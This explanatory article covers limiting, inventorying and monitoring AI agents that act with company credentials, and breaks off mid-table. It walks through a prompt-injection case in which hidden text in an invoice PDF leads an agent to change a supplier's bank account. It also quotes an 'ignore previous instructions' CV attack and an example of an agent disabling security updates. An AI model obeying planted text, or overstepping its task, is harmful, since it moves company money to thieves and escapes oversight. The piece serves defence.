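# Governing AI agents that hold company credentials: limits, separation and monitoring

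## What it means for an AI agent to act with a company's credentials

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it chooses and carries out actions itself. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces more text. Tools turn that text into actions such as opening a web page, running a command on a computer, saving a record or sending a message. The result of each action goes back into the model as text, and the model then produces the next step. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes this cycle as gathering context, acting and verifying the result, sometimes over dozens of actions for a single request.

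Companies use agents for programming and office work, and most office work happens inside accounts. An agent that answers customers or files expense claims has to log in to the mailbox or the finance system as an employee does, with credentials that prove identity. From then on it acts in the company's name. Limiting what it can do is partly an old problem, since companies have always had to decide who may do what in which system. The new part is how an agent chooses its next step.

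### How an agent differs from a script

Software has worked inside company accounts for decades. A script is a list of steps that a programmer wrote in advance, and a service account is a login for a program instead of a person. A script for invoices might open each attachment, copy the number in the bottom right corner and write it into a field called "total". If a supplier moves the total to the top of the page, the script fails. Because the script follows only the steps in its code, an administrator can read the code and grant the service account exactly the permissions those steps require.

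An agent can handle the moved total because nobody fixed its steps beforehand. In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on such systems. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, the agencies define them as systems that use AI models to interpret context, make decisions and act, often without continuous human intervention.

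Permissions for an AI agent are hard to write. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares an agent with a phone app, whose developer knows what the app is for and can list its permissions at installation. An agent has only a request in ordinary language. If a user tells it to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, it needs to open that page and write in the comment box. If the user then asks it to summarise the issue, it needs to read the page but no longer needs to write. The right permissions therefore change with the request. An agent that does the same job every day is easier to handle, because an administrator can work out its permissions once.

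### Passwords, sessions and tokens

A credential is anything that proves identity to a system. The most familiar kind is the password, but a clerk in an accounts department may type hers only once a morning. When she signs in to the accounting system with her password and a code from her phone, the site sends her browser a cookie, a short string of characters that the browser returns with every later request. The cookie keeps her logged in, and this logged-in state is called a session. During the session, the site accepts the cookie in place of both the password and the phone code. Notebookcheck points out that anyone who obtains the cookie can therefore enter the account without either.

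Programs often use other credentials. An API key is a long string that a program sends with its requests to another program. An access token lets software act on an account within stated permissions, such as reading mail but not sending it. Services often issue access tokens under a standard called OAuth after the user presses "Allow" on a consent page.

A privileged credential lets its holder read sensitive data, change important records or alter other people's access. Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, which means giving an identity only the permissions its task needs. For an agent, it is useful to measure reach, meaning the actions its credentials would allow if someone misled the agent or took it over. Reach tends to exceed what the agent does on a normal day. Pankit Desai, who runs the security company Sequretek, told PCQuest that it is difficult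 to define access precisely for a single task, so the permissions an agent receives through OAuth may well be broader than the task requires.

### Three places an agent can run

Where an agent runs largely settles whose credentials it holds.

An AI agent can run inside an employee's own browser. Claude in Chrome is an extension to Google's browser that lets Anthropic's model read pages, click, type and fill in forms. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome* states that the extension works on sites where the user is already signed in, so it needs no credentials of its own and acts through the employee's sessions. At installation the employee grants it permissions that include reading the text of web pages and controlling the browser, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*, which calls the product "still risky" even with its safety classifiers. Anthropic also advises users to keep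 it away from banking, health records and anything involving credentials, which excludes much of an accounts department's work.

An agent can also run commands on the employee's computer. Claude Code, another Anthropic product, works from the terminal, the window in which a user types commands. It can run any command the employee could run, so it can reach the files in her folders, including any that hold API keys, and use any command-line program she has already signed in to. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks before it writes outside the folder where it started, but Anthropic warns that this boundary is only a prompt, and a command the employee approves can still write wherever her account can. A sandbox, which restricts commands at the level of the operating system, is a separate setting. Claude Code can undo its edits to local files but not its changes to remote databases, which usually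 include the company's accounting system.

An agent can also run on the vendor's machines. OpenAI gives ChatGPT a browser on a separate computer in the cloud. *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* lists reconciling invoices and updating accounting records among its uses. The browser inherits no open tabs, saved passwords or cookies from the employee's laptop. When it reaches a login page it stops, and the employee enters her password in a secure form that the model cannot read. The session then stays in the cloud browser for later tasks until it expires or she clears it, and the agent can keep working when her computer is off. The agent therefore starts with no access and gains all the permissions of her role on each site where she signs in.

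OpenAI is also moving towards agents that don't use a person's login. When it launched its always-on agents, Dots, in September 2026, it previewed specialist agents that an employer sets up with their own identity and credentials for one defined job. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, reports that OpenAI tested invoice processing internally, among other jobs.

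Hiding the password from the model, as the cloud browser's sign-in form does, protects against password theft but does little to stop an agent from misusing the session it already has.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text planted in a page, message or file that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. David C, a technical director at the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application for interview, and the model may do so.

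SQL injection is a similar attack on web applications, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Developers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which mark the user's input as data so that the database engine never executes it. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, argues that there may be no equivalent fix for language models, because a model does not separate data from instructions internally and only predicts what comes next in a sequence of text. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to favour its user's instructions and by labelling outside text, but neither method guarantees that an attack will fail. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that if a check works 99 per cent of the time, an attacker can search for the one per cent of cases where it fails.

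An agent cannot ignore every instruction it finds in a document. If an invoice asks the customer to quote reference 4471 with the payment, a good agent quotes it. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish helpful instructions from harmful ones by where they came from and how far they change the task. A model that receives everything as one stream of text has trouble determining where an instruction came from.

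David C suggests treating the model as a confused deputy, an older term for a program with legitimate authority that someone tricks into using that authority for their own purpose. An attacker with no access to the accounting system needs only to get a sentence in front of an agent that has it. The central difficulty with agents that hold company credentials is that a misled agent sends a valid request with a valid credential, for an action its account may perform, so the application that receives the request has no grounds to refuse it.

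### The invoice agent

Suppose a manufacturer's accounts clerk hands her invoice work to an agent in her browser. The agent reads invoices as they arrive by email, checks them against order pages on the suppliers' websites, enters them in the accounting system and prepares a batch of payments, which the finance manager releases on Fridays. The job needs few permissions, but the agent has all of the clerk's because it works in her sessions.

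| System | What the task needs | What the clerk's login also allows |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Read messages and attachments in the invoice folder | Read all her mail, send as her, open password-reset links for other services |
| Supplier websites | View orders and deliveries | Place and cancel orders, change delivery addresses |
| Accounting system | Read supplier records and purchase orders, create draft invoices | Edit suppliers' bank details, add suppliers, export the customer list |
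| Bank website | Upload a batch of payments for the manager to release | Read statements, release small payments alone |

A thief breaks into the mailbox of a company's steel bracket supplier and emails the company an invoice for €18,400 from the supplier's real address. The PDF looks normal, but below the total is a paragraph in type too pale for a person to notice. It says that the supplier has changed banks, that the two companies have already confirmed the change by telephone, and that whoever processes the invoice should first enter the new account number in the supplier's record.

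The agent extracts the text of the PDF, and the extracted text doesn't show which words were in pale type. If the model treats the paragraph as part of its task, it opens the supplier's record, replaces the account number and saves. The browser sends the change with the clerk's session cookie. The accounting system confirms that the session is active and that her role may edit suppliers, then records the edit under her name. The agent then enters the invoice and adds it to the batch. On Friday the manager compares the list with the purchase orders, sees a known supplier and the expected amount, and releases the batch. The thief receives €18,400 and will receive every later payment to that supplier until the supplier asks why it hasn't been paid.

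Thieves also use this trick successfully on people, so many companies require staff to confirm any change of bank details by calling a number already on file. As Desai told PCQuest, an employee may have permission to do something and still recognise that it is out of place, but nobody can assume that an agent will. Writing the rule into the agent's instructions helps somewhat, but the thief wrote the planted paragraph with the rule in mind and included a false confirmation.

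### Where a control can sit

A preventive control makes an action impossible or holds it until somebody approves. A detective control lets the action through and records or reports it so that people can respond. A company can put either kind at any of six points between the PDF and the payment.

The identity system, which issues accounts and permissions, can give the agent its own login without permission to edit supplier records. Any attempt to save a change to those records then fails, whatever the model has produced. David C passes on the rule of thumb that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. A supplier may submit an invoice and ask for payment, so an agent reading a supplier's email may create a draft invoice. The agent should not be able to edit the manufacturer's records, because no supplier can.

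The agent product can ask for confirmation before risky steps and log them, but much depends on which steps count as risky. OpenAI designed its cloud browser to ask before payments and other actions that are hard to reverse, and Business Standard reports that Dots need explicit consent to change a password or permanently delete data. Changing a supplier's account number does not clearly fall into any of these categories, since no money moves when the agent saves the record.

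The browser can restrict the agent to certain sites, or keep it in a profile that isn't logged in to the bank. A list of permitted sites would not stop this attack, because the accounting system has to be on the list, but it would stop planted text from sending the agent to the thief's own website with the customer list.

The operating system can restrict what commands can access, and security software on the computer can record them. This suits an agent like Claude Code. An administrator can learn much less this way about an agent in a browser, because its work appears at that level as Chrome running normally.

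A network request can show what an agent is trying to do when a mouse click does not. For this reason, ceLLMate, a research system described by Christodorescu and colleagues, applies its rules for browser agents to the messages between browser and website. Anthropic also controls network requests in Claude Code's cloud sessions. The user's credential for GitHub, a site that stores program code, never enters the agent's machine. A proxy, which relays requests between that machine and GitHub, attaches the credential and rejects certain requests, such as those to delete a branch.

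Finally, the application can require a second person to approve any change of bank details, or hold payments to the new account for a week. Either rule works equally well when the thief has fooled the clerk instead of the agent.

Changing a control in one place does not change the controls elsewhere. For ChatGPT's plugins, OpenAI treats the provider's approval, the token's permissions and ChatGPT's action settings as separate checks. An administrator who tightens the policy on future actions does not withdraw consent already given at the provider.

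Detection is more useful when there is more time between the act and the loss. An alert on Monday about a changed account number leaves the manufacturer four days to call the supplier, but an alert that the agent has emailed the customer list to a stranger comes too late to get it back. Attackers usually need several attempts, though, and David C recommends watching for failed tool calls, which may be signs that someone is still refining an attack.

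Desai considers human approval of every automated transaction impractical at high volume and proposes that people review samples and investigate deviations instead. That is probably right for invoices, which may arrive by the hundred. It is much less convincing for changes of bank details, because a company this size might see only a handful a month, and a manager can approve each one before it takes effect.

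## Finding the agents in use and deciding which to allow

The manufacturer can require a second signature on changes to bank details without knowing who or what makes them. Most other controls apply to a particular agent, so somebody has to know that the agent exists, which accounts it uses and who is responsible for it. The clerk may have set up her invoice agent in ten minutes by adding a browser extension, without telling anyone.

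Employees bring in agents by connecting outside tools to company accounts, as well as by installing software. Okta, which sells software for managing logins, gives the examples of staff connecting Claude to Google Workspace or an AI notetaker to their calendars. Each connection an employee allows creates another identity that can reach the company's data and often has no owner. Okta describes an incident at an unnamed developer platform, where an employee had connected an outside AI tool to a corporate account without the IT department's knowledge. Attackers who broke into the tool used that connection to reach the platform's internal systems, API keys and access tokens, without needing a flaw in the platform's own software.

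### What counts as an entry

An inventory of agents has to draw on several places, because no single one shows them all.

| Entry | Where an administrator finds it | What the clerk's invoice work might leave there |
|---|---|---|
| Browser extension | Management console for the company's browsers | Claude in Chrome on her laptop |
| OAuth grant | List of connected apps in the mail or identity system | Permission for an outside tool to read her mail |
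| API key | Settings of the service that issued it | A key to the accounting system |
| Tool server, a program that offers agents a set of tools | The agent product's configuration files | A server that looks up purchase orders |
| Agent built into business software | That software's administrator settings | An assistant inside the accounting system |

The clerk's agent, in its original form, appears only in the top row. It uses her logged-in sessions and needs no OAuth grant, so a company that reviewed only grants would miss it. If she used ChatGPT's cloud browser instead, she would install nothing, and the clearest trace might be a login to the accounting system from one of OpenAI's machines.

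Some security vendors now merge these traces. Elba's *Release notes — July 2026* (2026) describes a pilot that combines OAuth grants, installed extensions, browser activity and the status of AI accounts into one record per application. The record keeps the source of each trace and the dates when Elba's software first and last detected it. The last date helps identify agents that nobody has used for months but that may still have all their permissions.

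The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the six cyber security agencies' joint guidance of 1 May 2026, recommends a stricter control than a list, which is a trusted registry that ties each agent's identity to an authorised role. Organisations should regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running, and refuse access to any agent or key missing from it. This works well for an agent with its own key, but it does nothing about the clerk's agent, which uses her cookie and so gives the accounting system no unregistered identity to refuse.

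### An owner, from creation to retirement

Each entry needs to name the person who owns the agent. Okta recommends a human owner for every agent, and the agencies want organisations to write legal accountability and ownership of risk into their policies. The clerk runs the invoice agent, but the better owner is probably the finance manager, who can decide what the agent may do and will have to explain a loss of €18,400.

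A company can settle most questions about a proposed agent with rules written beforehand. Gartner, a technology research and advisory firm, published six steps for managing agents in April 2026. UD's *What Is AI Agent Sprawl?* (2026) describes the first as deciding when and how staff may build agents, who may create and share them, and which connections to other systems they may use. The agencies would first ask whether the work needs an agent at all. If the manufacturer's larger suppliers could send invoices as structured data, a script could enter them, and no model would have to read a PDF from a stranger.

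An organisation has to renew its approval when an agent changes, and the agencies illustrate why with a scenario. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, but checks those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's permissions, alters contracts and approves payments. No alert is raised because the logs attribute these actions to a trusted agent.

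A vendor can also change what an agent is able to do. In July 2026 Anthropic gave Claude's connection to Microsoft 365, until then a search tool, the ability to send email, change mailbox settings and edit files. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), a company's Microsoft administrator must first consent to the wider permissions, and an administrator must then switch on the new tools. That is a sensible time to reopen the agent's inventory entry, because the agent the owner approved in June could not send email.

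To retire an agent, the company has to remove the program, revoke its tokens and keys at the services that issued them, and end its open sessions. If an agent's owner has left, the company has to find another owner or close the agent down. Leftover credentials are easy to overlook. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* warns former users of the discontinued browser not to assume that uninstalling it deletes its cookies. It also reminds anyone who exported passwords to delete the file, which contains them in readable form.

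### What the surveys measure

Many published figures suggest that companies have lost track of their agents. Okta's 2025 *AI at Work* survey is typical. It found that 91 per cent of organisations used agents, while 10 per cent of leaders reported a well-developed strategy for managing non-human identities. Okta repeats these figures without giving the sample size, and it sells a product for managing such identities. Non-human identities also include the service accounts that companies have had for decades, so part of the shortfall may predate agents. Okta's own summary drops "well-developed" and reports that 10 per cent have "a management strategy", which makes the finding sound worse.

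UD cites a 2026 survey by Gravitee, a company that sells software for managing APIs and agents. It found that 81 per cent of teams were past the planning phase, only 14.4 per cent had full security approval, and 88 per cent of organisations had confirmed or suspected security incidents that year. The last figure is very hard to interpret because it combines confirmed and suspected incidents, so it could include an organisation that found a harmless oddity in a log as well as one whose customer list was stolen.

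Gartner's evidence is better documented, although Gartner too sells advice on the problem. Its second-quarter survey of more than 2,000 chief information officers and technology executives found that 71 per cent of organisations expected to deploy agents within twelve months, while 21 per cent had the capabilities to govern them (Gartner, 2026). Some of that gap might close before the agents are deployed. In April, Gartner (2026) reported that 13 per cent of organisations thought they had the right governance for agents. The rise from 13 to 21 per cent is not evidence of progress, because the questions differed.

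These vendor-sponsored surveys agree that many managers feel unprepared, but they cannot count unapproved agents, because managers cannot report agents they don't know about. Software that inspects computers can do better. Briefly's *Keep AI browsers out of your enterprise, warns Gartner* quotes the security firm Cyberhaven as reporting that 27.7 per cent of organisations had at least one user with OpenAI's Atlas browser installed. However, that figure counts a company with one user the same as a company where a tenth of the staff use the browser.

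Gartner also predicts that an average Fortune 500 company will have more than 150,000 agents by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. A forecast of ten-thousandfold growth depends heavily on what Gartner counts as an agent, so a company would have to define the term for itself before comparing its own count with Gartner's.

### The argument over blocking

In December 2025 three Gartner analysts, Dennis Xu, Evgeny Mirolyubov and John Watts, recommended that organisations "block all AI browsers for the foreseeable future". They meant browsers such as Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, which send the user's pages, tabs and history to the vendor's cloud through a sidebar and can carry out transactions on websites.

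Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists the analysts' reasons for the ban, starting with prompt injection and errors such as an agent booking the wrong flight. A browser might also be lured to a phishing site and disclose credentials there, and employees might have the agent complete their security training for them. The analysts expected that organisations with little tolerance for risk might need to keep the ban longer than others.

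Javvad Malik of KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, told the magazine that blanket bans are rarely sustainable and that companies should assess the AI service behind each browser. Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* makes a fuller case against bans, arguing that the danger comes from the agent and its connection to the cloud, whichever application it runs in. An employee can paste a confidential document into a chatbot in any browser, and planted text can mislead an agent that doesn't use a browser. Microsoft has put an assistant into Word, Excel and Outlook, Slack has agents that take actions, and no company is going to ban Microsoft. The article recommends security products as the remedy, so it isn't disinterested, but its argument doesn't depend on them.

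By April 2026 another Gartner analyst, Max Goss, was making part of the critics' case. CloudFuze's *150,000 Agents by 2028* quotes his warning that employees who cannot work in approved tools "will likely go around the organization’s controls". Goss was speaking of agents in general, while the December advice concerned one kind of software, so the two positions are compatible, though they push a security manager toward different decisions.

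OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas on 21 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, Enterprise customers could use it only if their administrator enabled it. But anyone with a Mac and a free account could also use it, so an administrator's refusal did not stop employees from installing it and signing in with a personal account. OpenAI announced on 9 July 2026 that it would close Atlas, which stopped working on 9 August.

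On 15 October OpenAI added the features it had offered in Atlas to its ChatGPT extension for Chrome. The extension can now read open tabs and, in Work mode, send messages, fill in forms and download files on sites where the user is already signed in. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs* reports that OpenAI's examples include entering data into business systems. The extension is available on every ChatGPT plan. It has eight million users and requests permission at installation to read and change data on all websites, according to OKdiario's *ChatGPT ya puede controlar tus pestañas de Chrome* (2026). By default it asks before working on each new site, but the user can answer once for all sites. Google's Gemini assistant in Chrome has a similar function called auto browse, according to SMARTmania's *ChatGPT nyní umí nahlížet do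 záložek v prohlížeči* (2026).

So within eight months, a company that had blocked Atlas by name was blocking a discontinued product, while Atlas's functions had appeared in the browser the company had approved. The critics were right about that. A company that had banned the functions, and kept checking for them, would have had a rule that still applied in October and was easier to enforce, because it can manage Chrome extensions centrally. It would also have had no leftover copies of Atlas to find after the security updates stopped.

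There is less evidence for the claim that bans lead employees to hide their use of AI browsers. The claim is plausible, but Goss and Security Boulevard base it on experience. Settling it would require comparing unapproved use in companies that banned AI browsers with use in similar companies that allowed them.

### Making the decision hold

In Chrome, a company can enforce its decision through a policy applied to every browser it manages. An administrator finds the extension's identifier, the long string at the end of its Chrome Web Store address, and writes a rule for it. Google's *Configure ExtensionSettings policy* explains that an asterisk in place of the identifier sets the rule for every extension without one of its own. If that default rule is to block, employees can't install a new AI extension until somebody approves it. According to *Managing extensions via Chrome Enterprise Core*,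 Chrome's blocklist also disables copies that employees have already installed, and a separate list silently installs chosen extensions and prevents users from removing them. The manufacturer could therefore block all extensions by default and allow Claude in Chrome for two people in the accounts department.

Google's policy covers managed copies of Chrome. The ChatGPT extension also works in Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi, so an employee who can install Brave can get round the policy. Application allowlisting addresses this by having the operating system start only programs on an approved list. The list takes work to maintain because each new tool needs a request and a decision, but it would have blocked Atlas on the day it came out, even if no one had heard of it.

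An allowlist is weaker against new features in programs it already allows. In August 2026 Anthropic built a browser into Claude's desktop app, and The Next Web's *Claude now has its own browser* (2026) reported that it was on by default, including for Enterprise customers. Employees had nothing new to install, so neither the extension policy nor the allowlist would have caught it. Only the vendor's administrator settings could turn it off.

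Those settings also change. In August 2026 Anthropic told administrators that Claude in Chrome was off by default on Enterprise plans. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls*, it was on unless the organisation had already disabled it. If the organisation has enabled Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American law on health data, the extension stays off until an owner turns it on. An administrator who relied on the old default in the summer should check the setting now. Anthropic also lets users import cookies from another browser into the desktop app's browser by default, so that sites open already signed in. Turning this off does not remove cookies already imported.

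OpenAI chose the opposite default for plugins, which start disabled in Enterprise and Edu workspaces until administrators decide which roles get them, according to *Admin controls, security and compliance for plugins and apps*. A company that uses both vendors needs to record each setting and the date somebody last checked it.

These vendor settings govern the company's account, so the company's switches and site lists do not apply if the clerk signs in to the same extension with a personal Claude account. Anthropic provides a Chrome policy called forceLoginOrgUUID to prevent this. The administrator enters the identifier of the company's Claude organisation, and the extension then works only with that organisation, which is known as workspace pinning. With the login pinned, the other settings take effect. These are a switch for the whole organisation and, on Enterprise plans that use custom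 roles, a separate permission for each role. Anthropic recommends starting with a pilot group and a short list of trusted sites.

Pinning works for one vendor's extension, in browsers the company manages. On a private laptop, the clerk can run any agent and sign in to any company system that accepts a login from there. The company can refuse logins from computers it doesn't manage, and it can look for agents its rules didn't block by monitoring cloud traffic and the processes on its own machines.

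### How much risk to accept

Enforcement doesn't determine which work an agent may do. The agencies sort the risks into five categories, and the invoice agent is exposed to most of them. Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than it needs, as the clerk did. Design and configuration risks come from careless set-up, such as checking a permission only at start-up. Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended. The agencies give the example of an agent that must keep a system running and disables security updates because they would require a restart. Structural risks arise when connected agents and tools pass errors or planted instructions to one another. Accountability risks arise when nobody can reconstruct who or what caused a bad payment.

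They say organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also recommend deploying agents in phases, giving each one more access and independence as the organisation learns its limits, and they want people, never the agent, to decide which steps need approval.

Organisations have already gone well beyond this. The agencies themselves note that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence and support mission-critical work. In April and May 2026, Gartner asked 203 chief executives and senior business executives how they would speed up financial returns from AI, and 52 per cent named aggressively deploying AI agents as employees. These are intentions, and some of those agents will do routine, harmless work. But an agent working in accounts or sales would handle sensitive data every day, as employees there do.

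The advice is easier to follow if a company applies it to actions instead of whole jobs. The agencies suggest classifying each action by its likely impact, its likelihood and whether anyone can reverse it. Creating a draft invoice passes easily, because the clerk can delete a wrong one. Changing a supplier's account number fails, because the money may be gone before anyone notices. Reading the mailbox is harder to classify, because the invoices are not very sensitive but the clerk's login also opens the rest of her mail. On a strict reading of the guidance, the manufacturer should not allow the invoice agent until it can read invoices without access to the rest of her mail.

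## How an agent gets its credentials and how far they reach

The manufacturer can separate the invoices from the rest of the clerk's mail by changing how the agent gets access. The agent now works in her sessions, but the company could instead give it a key, its own account, or a token delegated by the clerk. The access method greatly affects how much damage the thief's paragraph in pale type could do.

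| Source of authority | Arrangement for the invoice agent | What the planted paragraph could reach |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk's session | The agent works in her signed-in browser | Everything her logins allow: suppliers' bank details, all her mail, small payments at the bank |
| A shared API key | An administrator creates one key to the accounting system, which a reporting script also uses | Every record the key opens, perhaps more than her role allows, but not her mail or the bank |
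| An identity of its own | An account that reads an invoice mailbox and supplier records and creates draft invoices | Other suppliers' invoices and records, and false drafts |
| Delegation | A token that names both her and the agent, for the same actions | The same, but only for suppliers she handles |

The last two rows are short because an administrator chose narrow permissions. If he gave the agent's own account the clerk's full role, the accounting system would record a different name, but an attacker could still use the planted paragraph to reach as much there as before.

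### Working in the employee's session

Session inheritance is popular because it requires no setup. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, counts it among the old mistakes that companies are repeating with agents. Its August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* describes people handing their own credentials to agents as a common pattern that makes it hard to hold anyone accountable for a transaction. The clerk never typed her password for the agent, but the accounting system still records the agent's transactions under her name. NIST raises a similar objection to agents that run on a laptop under the employee's user account.

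Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, would give agents minimal privileges of their own. "I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles," he told a conference in October, according to MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight*.

### Filling in a password the model never sees

Some products leave the employee's login in place and protect only the password, as the password manager 1Password does in its integration with Claude. Before the integration is first used, Claude's desktop app has to pair with 1Password's. 1Password checks the Claude app's code signature to confirm that Anthropic published it, and the user confirms the pairing. Each new agent session then gets its own cryptographic keys, so one session cannot use a login that the user approved for another.

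Suppose the invoice agent reaches the bracket supplier's login page. It asks 1Password for a login and may add a reason. 1Password treats the request as untrusted text and uses it only to look up matching entries. A window shows the clerk the matching entries, and she picks one and approves it. *1Password for Claude* (Cohen and Culea, 2026) illustrates this approval with a fingerprint. 1Password's browser extension fills in the login only if the page matches the website saved with that entry. Claude stops reading the page while this happens. The extension submits the form, checks whether the submission went through and, if it failed, clears the fields before Claude looks at the page again. Claude receives the entry's title, username and website, and a message of success or failure.

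A planted instruction cannot make the agent email a password it never had. The address check also protects against phishing sites.

As with ChatGPT's cloud browser, the agent then has the clerk's session, and 1Password says its guarantees end there. The extension discards its copy of the login within nine hours, but the website controls how long the session lasts. The clerk can approve or refuse access to each account that she isn't already signed in to. If her bank session is open in the same browser, the agent doesn't need a password for the bank, so 1Password doesn't ask for her approval.

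The integration runs only on Macs. It doesn't support passkeys and may not work on sites where people sign in through Google, according to 1Password's set-up page. Anthropic leaves it off by default for organisations, and a company with a 1Password business account has a separate policy to set there.

### Keys and accounts for programs

With an API key, the agent no longer has to work through the clerk's browser. The administrator creates the key in the accounting system and pastes it into the agent's configuration. The key does not give access to the clerk's mailbox or the bank, which is an improvement. However, NIST notes that API keys usually give broad access to a service and do not identify who is using them, so anyone who obtains the key can call the service. People also leave keys in readable form in configuration files and logs. An agent that can read those files could be misled into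 sending the key to an attacker, who could then use it without the agent. And if the reporting script uses the same key, the administrator cannot revoke one program's access without stopping the other.

NIST prefers to treat each agent as an entity with its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. The SPIFFE standard is one way to do this without pasting secrets into files. Under SPIFFE, the infrastructure that runs a program confirms which program it is, issues it a cryptographic identity document, and replaces that document automatically.

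For the manufacturer, this would mean an account called something like "invoice-agent". Suppliers would send invoices to a separate mailbox, the only one the agent's account could read, so the agent would not have access to the clerk's mail. The planted paragraph could still lead the agent to create a false draft in the accounting system, but the agent could not change an account number.

How narrowly a company can limit an agent's access depends on the applications the agent uses. If the accounting package offers only "clerk" and "administrator" roles, the agent's account can do at least everything a clerk can, whatever the account is called. A supplier's website may allow each customer only one login.

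An agent that works for several employees needs permissions that cover all of their work. A junior clerk who may see only domestic suppliers could therefore get records on foreign ones by asking the agent, because the accounting system checks only the agent's role. The agent would then be a confused deputy, using its wider access on the clerk's behalf, even though no one had planted any text.

### Tokens that name the person and the agent

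Delegation handles the junior clerk's case by putting both the clerk's and the agent's identities into the request. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2020, defines the technique. A program sends a token it already has to an authorisation server, which issues tokens, and asks for a different one. The standard allows two results. Under impersonation, the new token names only the clerk, so it does not show the accounting system that an agent is involved. Under delegation, the agent also proves its own identity, and the new token names the clerk as its subject and the agent in a field called "act", short for actor.

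The accounting system can then check the permissions of both the clerk and the agent, and allow only what both may do. The junior clerk's agent cannot open foreign suppliers because the clerk herself isn't allowed to, and the senior clerk's agent cannot change bank details because the agent's own permissions don't include it.

The clerk also has to agree to this particular agent. A draft that has since expired, IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, proposed that the consent request name the agent, which must later prove it is the one she agreed to. WorkOS, which sells login software to developers, explains that the authorisation server compares the two names before it issues a token with fields for the user, the client program and the agent.

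The rules are even less settled for chains of agents, as when the invoice agent passes the PDF to a second agent that only extracts figures. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, note that the 2020 standard lets a token list earlier actors but sets no common rules for preserving or checking that list from one exchange to the next. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds no consistent way to represent an agent acting for a person across different kinds of token. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), is further along because an IETF working group has adopted it and is continuing it under a new name. For now, a company should not assume that the record of who delegated what will carry over from one vendor's system to another's.

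### Narrowing a token

A token for the whole accounting system gives an agent more access than it needs to enter one invoice. An administrator can limit the token in several ways, which protect against different risks.

A scope is a named permission in a token, such as "create invoices". Scopes tend to be coarse, and this one would cover every supplier. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets the agent request a narrower permission, such as creating one draft invoice for the bracket supplier up to €20,000. The token can also name the service it is for, so that the mail system rejects a token meant for the accounting system.

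A short token lifetime limits the damage from theft. If a token expires after ten minutes, a thief who finds it in a log the next day can't use it. NIST observes that companies often run agents for a few minutes at a time but overlook that their credentials should be just as temporary. Expiry does little to stop an agent that the PDF has already misled, because the agent can act while the token is valid and ask for another when it runs out.

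Binding also protects against token theft. An ordinary access token is a bearer token, which works for whoever presents it. Under a standard called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the agent's program holds a private key and signs a proof for each request, while the token contains a fingerprint of the matching public key. The service refuses any request whose proof doesn't match, so a thief who copies the token but not the private key can't use it. The check doesn't stop harmful requests from a misled agent, because the agent still has the key.

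Attenuation means that a token can lose permissions as one agent hands it to another but can never gain any. Macaroons, a type of token that Google researchers devised, achieve this with a chain of signatures. The accounting system computes the first signature from a secret key and the token's identifier:

s₀ = HMAC(secret key, identifier)

HMAC is a function that anyone with the key can compute and nobody can run backwards. To add the restriction "bracket supplier only", the holder uses the old signature as the key for a new one:

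s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "bracket supplier only")

It then passes on s₁ and withholds s₀. The recipient can add further restrictions in the same way, but it cannot remove this one without s₀. The accounting system, which has the secret key, repeats the calculation and checks the result. The invoice agent could therefore give the agent that reads PDFs a token for one attachment. If the pale paragraph misleads that second agent, the agent can use the token to open only that attachment.

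With just-in-time approval, nobody holds a sensitive permission between tasks. The permission to change the bracket supplier's account number would exist only after the finance manager approved that change, and would end once it was made. This works while requests are rare. NIST compares frequent requests with "MFA bombing", in which attackers send sign-in prompts to a victim's phone until the victim presses "approve". For routine work, NIST proposes that the user approve a plan for the whole task. That seems sensible for invoices, since a change of bank details would not be in the plan and the request for it would stand out.

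Revocation withdraws a permission before it expires. Some services check each request's token with the issuer, so they reject a revoked token immediately. Others check only the token's signature and keep accepting it until it expires, which is another reason for short lifetimes. Whoever revokes the invoice agent's token must also make sure that the tokens derived from it stop working.

### An experiment with 8,100 actions

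In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) combine these measures and test them against the assumption that an attacker fully controls the model's output, an assumption that suits invoices well. From this they derive eight requirements. They also examine what four widely used products provide by default: the agent-building frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and the authorisation specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tool servers.

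| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen | MCP |
|---|---|---|
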